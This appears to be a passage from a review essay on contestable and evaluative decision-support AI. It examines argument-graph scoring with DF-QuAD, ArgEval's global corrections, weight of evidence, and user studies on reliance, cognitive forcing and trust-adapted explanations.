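If there are none, F is 0. Let vₐ be the combined attack, vₛ the combined support and v₀ the argument's base score. Its final strength σ is then:

σ = v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ), if the attack is at least as strong as the support

σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ), if the support is stronger

For example, the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporting argument is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the attacking argument is that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. If the model scores the supporting argument at 0.8 and the attacking argument at 0.6, the support is stronger by 0.2. The claim's final score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system accepts it.

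A user may object that tradition is weak evidence and lower the supporter's score from 0.8 to 0.4. The attack is then stronger than the support by 0.2, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the answer changes to "false". She could instead keep the supporter's score at 0.8 and add an argument against it, that many traditional remedies don't work. If she gives this argument a score of 0.5, the supporter's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which has the same effect on the claim. The second correction has the advantage of recording her reason.

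A weakness of the rule is that it treats all of an argument's supporters or attackers as separate evidence, even when they make the same point. Suppose the user has lowered the supporter to 0.4, but the graph also contains the argument that people have drunk milk for coughs for generations, again at 0.4. This second supporter is the first in other words, yet it raises the combined support to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. That exceeds the attack of 0.6 and puts the claim back above the threshold, at 0.52. Someone has to notice the repetition and delete one of the two arguments.

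### Accuracy comes mostly from the model's own confidence

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets cover common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. They tested seven language models on all three sets and the larger GPT-4o only on the medical set. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two most recent models and the average over all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

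| Method | GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | GPT-4o mini, reasoning | GPT-4o mini, medical | GPT-4o, medical | Average of all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% | 85% | 67% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 79% | 74% | 71% | 82% | 66% |
| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% | 85% | 69% |
| Two arguments, neutral start | 74% | 66% | 62% | 74% | 61% |
| Six arguments, neutral start | 78% | 67% | 65% | 76% | 62% |
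| Two arguments, start at model's confidence | 81% | 74% | 71% | 83% | 67% |
| Six arguments, start at model's confidence | 81% | 75% | 71% | 80% | 66% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs comparably to a chain of thought, but this is true only of the versions in which the claim starts at the model's own confidence. With a neutral start, where the arguments alone determine the answer, average accuracy is about seven points below a chain of thought. The versions that start at the model's confidence are no more accurate on average than that confidence without any arguments. The arguments therefore seem to neither lower nor raise accuracy much.

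One of the paper's examples, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows why. The language model Mixtral gave the supporting argument a score of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. For DF-QuAD to produce that result, the claim must have started at about 0.7. The arguments therefore raised the score by only about 0.05, and the claim would have counted as true without them.

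Accuracy also depends a lot on how the system obtains the scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking the model for a score with three methods that generate ten responses and measure how much they differ. Asking directly was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 set-ups. In one set-up, with Gemma 2 and a neutral start, accuracy was 65.6% with direct asking and between 46.4% and 52.6% with the other methods, compared with 50% for guessing. By contrast, when Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with another formula, accuracy hardly changed.

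Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each set-up only once. All the models in both papers are now old, and current ones would probably write and score arguments better. But they would also answer direct questions better, so the main reason to compute answers from arguments is the possibility of correcting them.

### Correcting one answer

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a formula should have if people are to contest its results. First, raising the base score of an argument for the claim must never lower the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of an argument against it must never increase that strength. Second, the same must hold for adding an argument of either kind. An argument is for the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, since an attack on an attacker helps the claim. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD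 has both properties.

A chain of thought doesn't guarantee how a correction will affect the answer. If a user tells a chatbot that its third step is wrong, it may change its answer, keep it, or apologise and repeat the mistake. With DF-QuAD, the user knows in which direction a correction can move the result, though the result may not change at all. For example, if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, adding others has no effect.

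The guarantee also covers mistaken corrections. In the paper's example of a successful correction, the system had wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Someone noticed a fallacy in the argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which made the answer correct. A user who wrongly suspected a fallacy in a sound argument could reverse a correct answer just as easily.

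*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where people can make such corrections. A user types a question with two possible answers, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and sees the arguments as a tree of boxes, with green links for support and red ones for attack. She can move a slider to change a score, or press a button to add a supporting or attacking argument. She can also describe new information in a chat, and the software turns it into an argument. If she uploads PDFs, the model draws on them when it writes its arguments.

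The website limits the tree to two layers below the claim so that users aren't overwhelmed. But it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a tree can have eight arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second. Few people would check 72 arguments and their scores. The smallest setting gives only two arguments, which may omit something important.

### Correcting the general model behind many answers

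A correction on this website affects one graph. If someone asks a similar question the next day, the language model writes new arguments and may repeat the mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this kind of correction local contestation. The paper's system, ArgEval, also allows global contestation, in which a correction to one case changes the answers to later ones.

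Before ArgEval is given any case, a language model reads the relevant guidelines, lists the available options and builds a general argument graph for each one. Every argument has a condition that states when it applies. One argument against brain surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well a patient can function from 0 to 100. For a new patient, the language model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location from a description of the patient. The software then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each option from the rest.

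The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They combined four ages, three results of a genetic test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes into 360 imaginary patients, and a language model wrote a short description of each. The system scored nine treatments for every patient. The correct labels ("recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended") came from rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed, so the test measures agreement with those rules rather than benefit to patients.

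When the researchers gave two language models the guidelines and asked them directly, their scores matched 87.8% and 86.3% of the labels. ArgEval's 16 variants matched between 44.3% and 88.2%. The best variant is competitive, but the researchers identified it using the same patients they tested it on, and small design choices had large and inconsistent effects. ArgEval's main practical advantage is that it generates less text, with even its wordiest variant producing less than half as much as the direct method.

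The measure is also lenient because the score ranges for the labels overlap. "Recommended" matches scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label, so it helps that the researchers also measured how well the system ranked the treatments, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

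To show global contestation, the researchers chose a variant with middling results and one patient for whom it had made two mistakes. It had ranked both surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy (60 gray) above the chemotherapy drug temozolomide, although neither was suitable. In the general graph for the high dose, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those in favour. The graph for surgery already contained the right objection, but the software had not applied it to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts the software had to extract so that it would.

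These changes raised the match rate for all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 of the 3,240 labels. The ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. That is a large gain from one patient, but the test made it easy for a correction to carry over. A third of the imaginary patients had a tumour in the thalamus and differed from one another only in age, sex, genetic test and Karnofsky score, while real patients vary much more. The people who made the correction had also built the system and knew the right labels.

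Someone who spots a wrong recommendation has to decide where the fault lies, because this determines which other patients the correction will affect.

| What is wrong | What to correct | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the patient's age. | The extracted fact | This patient |
| An argument is sound in general but weak for this patient, for a reason the conditions don't cover. | The score in this patient's graph | This patient |
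| An argument is too strong or too weak in general. | The score in the general graph | Every patient who meets its condition |
| The software misunderstands a medical term. | The description of the fact to extract | Every patient to whom the term may apply |

Mistaking the second kind of fault for the third would be dangerous. Suppose a doctor lowers the score for high-dose radiotherapy because one patient lives too far from the hospital for 30 sessions. If she makes the change in the general graph, the system will be less likely to recommend the treatment to patients who live nearby. A hospital could reduce this risk by rerunning old cases after every general change and having a second doctor review any recommendations that change.

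Global contestation also offers what the webshop owner lacked, a way to correct an unfair rule and not only the facts of her case. In a system like ArgEval, the rule would be an argument with a condition and a score, and changing it would change every later decision that relies on it. The technology doesn't determine who may change the rule, and the police would be unlikely to let a suspect do it.

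### What the graph does not explain

A fixed calculation produces the answer from the graph, so the graph faithfully explains that last step. Freedman and colleagues compare their method to a decision tree, whose rules also faithfully explain its output. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a decision tree applies the same rules to every case, so an expert can check them once. An argumentative language model writes new arguments for every claim, with some randomness, and might give a different answer if it is given the same claim again. ArgEval is closer to a decision tree because it reuses its graphs.

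Every step except the last is as opaque as before. The graph shows that the milk drinker's traditional remedy scored 0.8, but not why. If the claim mentioned that a Stanford professor believes it, the scores might rise without any argument mentioning the professor. The unfaithfulness would then be in the scores instead of the answer. The design limits this risk because each request for a score contains only the argument and the statement it bears on, so a hint elsewhere in a conversation cannot affect the score. Researchers could measure the remaining risk with the method of Karvonen and colleagues, by editing details of a claim that shouldn't matter and recording whether the scores change.

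An argument can also have the wrong role in the graph. The attacking argument in the Kepler example begins with a lack of access to precise historical records. That is a reason to be unsure whether Spain banned the books, but hardly evidence that it didn't. Mixtral still gave the argument 0.70 as an attack.

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) criticise systems that compute answers from arguments for never checking the base scores, or whether each link should be an attack or a support. They took 112 argument graphs that people had annotated and inserted faults, such as a missing field or a link to an argument that didn't exist. A language model found nearly all the faults, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of the correct graphs it gave different verdicts on identical input. An ordinary program found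 every fault and raised no false alarms, but such a program can only check the form of a graph. Bąba and Chudziak leave questions of content, such as whether 0.8 is a reasonable score for a traditional remedy, to language models and, in the last resort, to people.

Small errors in the scores can reverse the answer. If the claim about milk starts at a neutral score, it is judged true when its supporting argument scores 0.61 and its attacking argument 0.60, but false when the supporting argument scores 0.59. A language model's estimates are not precise enough to justify a distinction of 0.02. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want to use such graphs to rank several options. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, they list robustness to small changes among the properties a ranking should have, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas provide it. A display could at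 least warn the user when a small change to one score would reverse the answer.

### Can people find the errors?

Supporters of the approach accept that language models make mistakes, but reply that people can inspect the graph and correct the mistakes. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a proposal for AI that reasons with people rather than for them. In its medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease that the drug treats. The physician adds that the patient has a condition that rules the drug out. The system recalculates and may recommend an alternative. The system can gather a great deal of evidence, while the physician knows the patient and decides which risks are acceptable.

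They also want every argument to link to the passage it came from. This would answer part of the objection about opacity, because a physician who can read the source has less need to know why the model produced the argument. The link wouldn't justify the score, though, and an argument the model writes from memory has no source to link to.

The reply depends on people finding the errors, and no published study appears to show that they do. Freedman and colleagues only planned to test their method with people. The paper on ArgLLM-App reports no user study, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question how easily people can find and correct mistakes, whether this takes longer than working alone, and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

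*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In its online experiment, 204 people saw a language model's reasoning either as text or as an argument map with supporting and opposing links. Both formats came from the same underlying map, so only the presentation differed. On verbal reasoning tasks, the maps improved trust calibration, which is how well people's trust matches whether the AI is right. The benefit was larger on hard questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. On visual tasks, the maps made calibration worse.

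Participants tended to prefer the format that helped them less, so many people might choose the wrong format if given the choice. They found the maps more demanding and less satisfying on the verbal tasks, where the maps helped, and more engaging on the visual tasks, where they did harm. The experiment also leaves the supporters' reply largely untested, because the model produced its answer before it drew the map, and participants could expand and read the map but couldn't change a score to get a new answer.

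Users' corrections to a graph also have to fix more answers than they spoil. If a system is right on 83 of 100 claims, as GPT-4o was on the medical claims with two arguments, users who correct 30% of the 17 wrong answers but spoil 6% of the 83 right ones gain almost nothing, since they fix about five answers and spoil about five. Users have many chances to spoil right answers, because every claim comes with fluent arguments on both sides.

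People are probably least likely to find an error when the model has left out an argument. A user can examine a doubtful score on the screen, but she can only supply a missing objection if she already knows it. An oncologist may well notice that a graph omits a contraindication, but someone who asks whether milk helps a cough probably doesn't know what the research says.

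## Showing evidence for and against instead of a justified recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system presents evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user chooses to consider. For many decisions, Miller argues, the system should do this instead of recommending an answer. Systems that compute answers from arguments still give the user an answer and leave her to find what is wrong with it.

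Miller illustrates the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to decide. In a poll during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most explainable AI nevertheless works like Bluster.

### Why withhold the recommendation?

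A person given a recommendation with a justification can only accept or reject it. If she rejects it, she gets little further help from the system. Even a contrastive explanation only supports the system's own choice. A dermatologist can learn from it why a mole is a melanoma rather than a naevus, but not what evidence would favour a naevus. Miller thinks this encourages fixation, in which people look for evidence for one hypothesis and neglect the rest.

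A justification also requires the doctor to judge the system's reasoning as well as the symptoms. She wants to know what is wrong with the patient, but the justification explains why the system produced its output.

Experts, by contrast, work by testing hypotheses. Miller relies on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experienced decision makers intuitively narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence about each. He also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

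Rudolph's finding is a better argument for showing objections than for withholding recommendations. A recommendation could serve as the early conclusion, as long as the system also showed the evidence against it.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software highlights the three most likely without ranking them. She selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it. The asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

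Miller recommends showing evidence for and against when decisions are fairly rare, have medium or high stakes and leave a person accountable. For decisions made at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work best. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the method is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

### Weight of evidence

To build such a system, one needs a measure of how strongly each finding supports each hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapt a measure called weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

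woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less common, and zero if it makes no difference. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount by which the finding changes the log odds of the hypothesis:

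log odds after the finding = log odds before it + woe(h : e)

Suppose one in ten of the moles that reach a clinic is a melanoma. The odds are 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. This mole has an irregular border, which 80% of melanomas and 20% of other moles have, so the border has a weight of log(80/20) = 1.39. It has not grown since last year, which is true of 30% of melanomas and 90% of other moles, so the lack of growth has a weight of log(30/90) = −1.10. The sum is −2.20 + 1.39 − 1.10 = −1.91, which corresponds to a probability of 13%. The two findings together slightly favour melanoma, but melanoma remains unlikely because only one in ten moles at the clinic is a melanoma.

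LIME and SHAP explain a model's final probability, which mixes the findings with this starting rate. Weight of evidence separates the two, which may help because people often neglect starting rates. However, when Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tutorial on their tool, seven struggled with the starting rates, and most of the ten ignored them or used them wrongly. They could still answer most questions about a model with the tool's help. Doctors are unlikely to find starting rates easier to understand.

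Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose an asymmetric shape also has a weight of 1.39, but always occurs together with an irregular border. The shape adds no information, yet a model that treats the two as independent counts the same evidence twice and raises the probability from 13% to 37%. The DF-QuAD rule also counts a point twice when it appears in two arguments.

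*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows the evidence in an image for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. The tool expresses this evidence as visual concepts instead of pixels.

Yin and colleagues propose replacing weight of evidence with their scored argument graphs. Weight of evidence in its basic form links findings directly to hypotheses. In their example of a graph, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. They regard the resulting ranking as the system's preference, not a decision, but a user may treat the top option as a recommendation. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses followed most of its wrong first choices.

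### Guessing house prices

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of the idea. The researchers asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction. One group also saw a model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

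The Brier score in the table measures how well people's confidence matched their success, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave to her answer and the result, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
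| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than the other two groups and took no longer. Its members were also better at telling good predictions from bad ones, agreeing with the model 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with eight points in the group that saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction without showing the alternatives did not help. It made people agree with the model less often whether it was right or wrong.

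The improvement in the Brier score was small, though, and all three averages were poor. Anyone who gave every answer a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of the groups. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the evidence was better than no help.

The benefit also depends on the model being wrong so often. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, the hypothesis-driven group's answers matched the model's about 7 percentage points less often when the model was right and 21 points less often when it was wrong. Suppose that people behaved the same way with a better model and always chose the right price when they avoided the model's wrong one. Withholding the prediction would then produce more right answers only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With three prices to choose from, people would sometimes avoid the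 model's wrong price but choose the other wrong one, which would lower that threshold.

The display also did not fully hide the model's prediction. Because the data contained equal numbers of houses in each price class, the prediction was the price with the greatest total weight, and participants could find it by comparing the charts. In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. The hypothesis-driven group referred to the evidence more often than the others and noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone chose it, although the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, and showing both sides cannot help when the model has no evidence for the correct answer.

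### Guessing incomes

A later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, including age, education and whether the person worked part-time. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6, which was meant to raise the stakes. SHAP divided the facts into those for and against a high income, and the software presented them as bar charts and text. The evaluative AI group had to press buttons to see the evidence.

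| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in the Brier score were not significant, so the evaluative AI group may have scored worst by chance. Its members took significantly longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation, but they didn't report significantly more mental effort.

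Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI, as they do with recommendations. If so, the design failed to make people examine the case themselves, which was its purpose.

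### Why the two results differ

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Facts per case | 6 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 50% on the chosen houses | 75% on the individuals used |
| Evidence | Partly on screen by default | On request |
| Comparison that favours or fails to favour the idea | Evidence for one price, with the prediction | No AI, and three other kinds of help |

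The number of possible answers probably matters a lot. With only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and there are no other hypotheses to explore. Miller had in mind problems such as diagnosis, which have several possible answers.

The accuracy of the models matters too, because withholding advice protects people from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice. By the calculation above, these two effects would cancel out in the house-price task at an accuracy close to the income model's 75%.

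The studies also made different comparisons. In the house-price experiment, people who saw the prediction received evidence about only one price, while the hypothesis-driven group received it about all three. That group may have benefited from the extra evidence rather than from the missing recommendation. Kornowicz separated these effects by giving two groups the same evidence, one with a recommendation and one without. The group without it scored slightly better (0.185 against 0.201, where lower is better), but this difference may be due to chance.

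A score based on four estimates varies a lot by chance, and Kornowicz chose his sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. The effect on house prices was small, so his experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. Both experiments used lay people, although the theory is about how experts think.

### The same accuracy with different errors

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked for effects that accuracy does not reveal. The study asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, such as four words that are types of fish. Some words were meant to mislead. One group had no AI, three groups received GPT-4 recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and the hypothesis-driven group could explore evidence but received no recommendation.

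The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts, F the share of false ones that she accepts, and Z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then:

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For example, someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 0. A second person who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones has the same sensitivity but a threshold of −0.5, because she needs less evidence to say yes. If half the themes are real, the two get 69% and 67% of the answers right, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them. But a forensic analyst who worked like the second person would accuse many more innocent people.

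The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. All three groups with recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people without AI, by 0.19 for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for one with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold was only 0.09 lower, which was not significant. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

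Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias, but the starting threshold was 1.16, which is very cautious, so recommendations moved people towards neutral. That shift may be harmful in a criminal investigation, where a false match can be worse than a missed one, but it may help in cancer screening. The thresholds of the hypothesis-driven group and the group with a bare recommendation were also only 0.10 apart, so the two groups were not clearly different.

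### Thinking before seeing the advice

A less radical solution is to keep the recommendation but make people think before they see it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted it. All three designs included an explanation with the suggestion. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

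| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient for a meal, forced thinking reduced how often people chose it from 64% to 48%. They were still much less accurate on those meals than people without AI. Their overall accuracy didn't improve either, so they evidently did worse on other meals.

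Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the AI's errors, only people who enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both they and other people got better at finding the ingredient. Miller objects that these designs still work like Bluster, with only a pause added before the opinion.

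Answering first doesn't ensure that people read the explanation afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was correct about 73% of the time, and three of the four groups also received an explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it didn't follow the instruction. They had little reason to read that explanation, because the AI's suggestion matched their first prediction. Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on the AI's output when the suggestion matched their first prediction.

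When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own. The longer they had taken over their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Spillner and colleagues therefore ask whether answering first might also make people reject good advice. Their analysis was exploratory, since they had planned the study to answer other questions. People may also take longer over a choice for many reasons. But the result fits Schoeffer and colleagues' warning that people may cling to a first guess.

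Text explanations persuaded people most, but they also persuaded people when the AI was wrong. Participants without AI experience who read them switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Evaluative AI shows every user the evidence for and against an answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), which side the system shows instead depends on how much the user trusts it. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed imaginary patients, 30 cases each. For each case, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, and answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

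Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a case predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own first answer, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower.

The system therefore added a short explanation supporting its prediction when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the prediction might be wrong. For a diagnosis of bronchitis, for example, the counter-explanation might mention another illness that could cause the same symptoms. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation in advance.

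Srinivasan and Thomason report up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy. They measure inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice accepted to the share of correct advice rejected, which gives both errors the same weight even if one is much rarer. The 38% and 20% figures are the best results from several comparisons, and they cover only cases in which trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The benefits were smaller across all disagreements, regardless of trust.

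The timing of explanations mattered as well as their content. Showing supporting explanations in every case was less useful than showing them only when trust was low, and it reduced the doctors' accuracy. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than occasional ones, perhaps because people stopped reading them. This is a problem for any system that always shows objections.

A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance among lay people, even though it gave them no new information. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from the interruption. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking had no such benefit, so the reasons probably mattered in that case.

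A further test with lay people used the language model Llama 3.1 in place of the simulated AI. When participants disagreed with the model and their trust was low or high, accuracy was 67.8% with adapted explanations and 58.4% without. With adapted explanations, participants accepted 42% of wrong advice when their trust was high, down from 56%, and rejected 44% of correct advice when their trust was low, down from 65%.

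Each group had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors. The explanations could also affect trust, so low-trust cases in one group may not be comparable to those in another. Outside an experiment, the system would have to know the user's level of trust. The researchers tried to infer it from each session's history, but none of their five methods reliably identified low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, whereas a doctor in practice may wait weeks for a biopsy or never find out.

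A system that responds to distrust with reasons in its own favour also raises an ethical problem. A person may distrust the system because it is bad, in which case it is persuading her to ignore a sound judgment. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system tracks their trust, and they acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate if the AI is much better than the user. It would be safer to compare users' trust with the system's record on similar cases than to treat every low trust score as something to correct.

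### Is the extra effort worth it?

How much extra time evaluative AI takes depends on the task. It took no longer than a recommendation for house prices and about ten seconds longer for each income. In the word puzzles, the hypothesis-driven group took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. For a fraud analyst with 200 reports a day, 20 more seconds on each would add more than an hour. For a doctor deciding on an operation, the delay is trivial, and even a small improvement would justify it. In theory, the case for evaluative AI is strongest for decisions like the doctor's, but none of the three experiments involved one, and the case is weakest for the kinds of decision they did test.

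It is also unclear how much people would like this approach. Nearly everyone in Miller's audience preferred Prudence, but they were imagining a friend's advice on a difficult decision, and people who work with such a tool every day may feel differently. The three experiments measured speed, accuracy and effort, not whether people liked the approach.

Showing the evidence on both sides only when the system disagrees with a person's first answer would miss the cases in which both make the same mistake. It would save effort and reach people when they are paying attention, but they would be unlikely to notice a shared mistake on their own. Spillner and colleagues found that once the AI had agreed with a choice, people reversed it in only 0.68% of cases.

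## Whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors

An explanation is supposed to help a person decide who is right when she and the AI disagree. By 2021 several experiments seemed to confirm this, because people made more accurate decisions with an AI that explained its answers than alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this evidence. In nearly all the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, even a worthless explanation can raise their accuracy by making them follow its advice more often.

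### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews, and people working alone in pilot tests scored 85% to 87%. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. The basic version of the AI gave its answer and its confidence. Other versions also highlighted influential words in the review or, for the logic questions, added a short argument based on an exam-preparation book. About 100 people took part in each condition.

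On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and with highlighted words the beer review score was 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

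The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The researchers also tested an AI that explained its second choice as well when its confidence was low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

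Complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is uncommon. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers an almost entirely different and more recent set of experiments. It also finds a gain over people alone and no advantage over the better partner. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which could mean that they help people catch errors, but could equally mean that they make people accept more advice from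 an AI that is better than they are.

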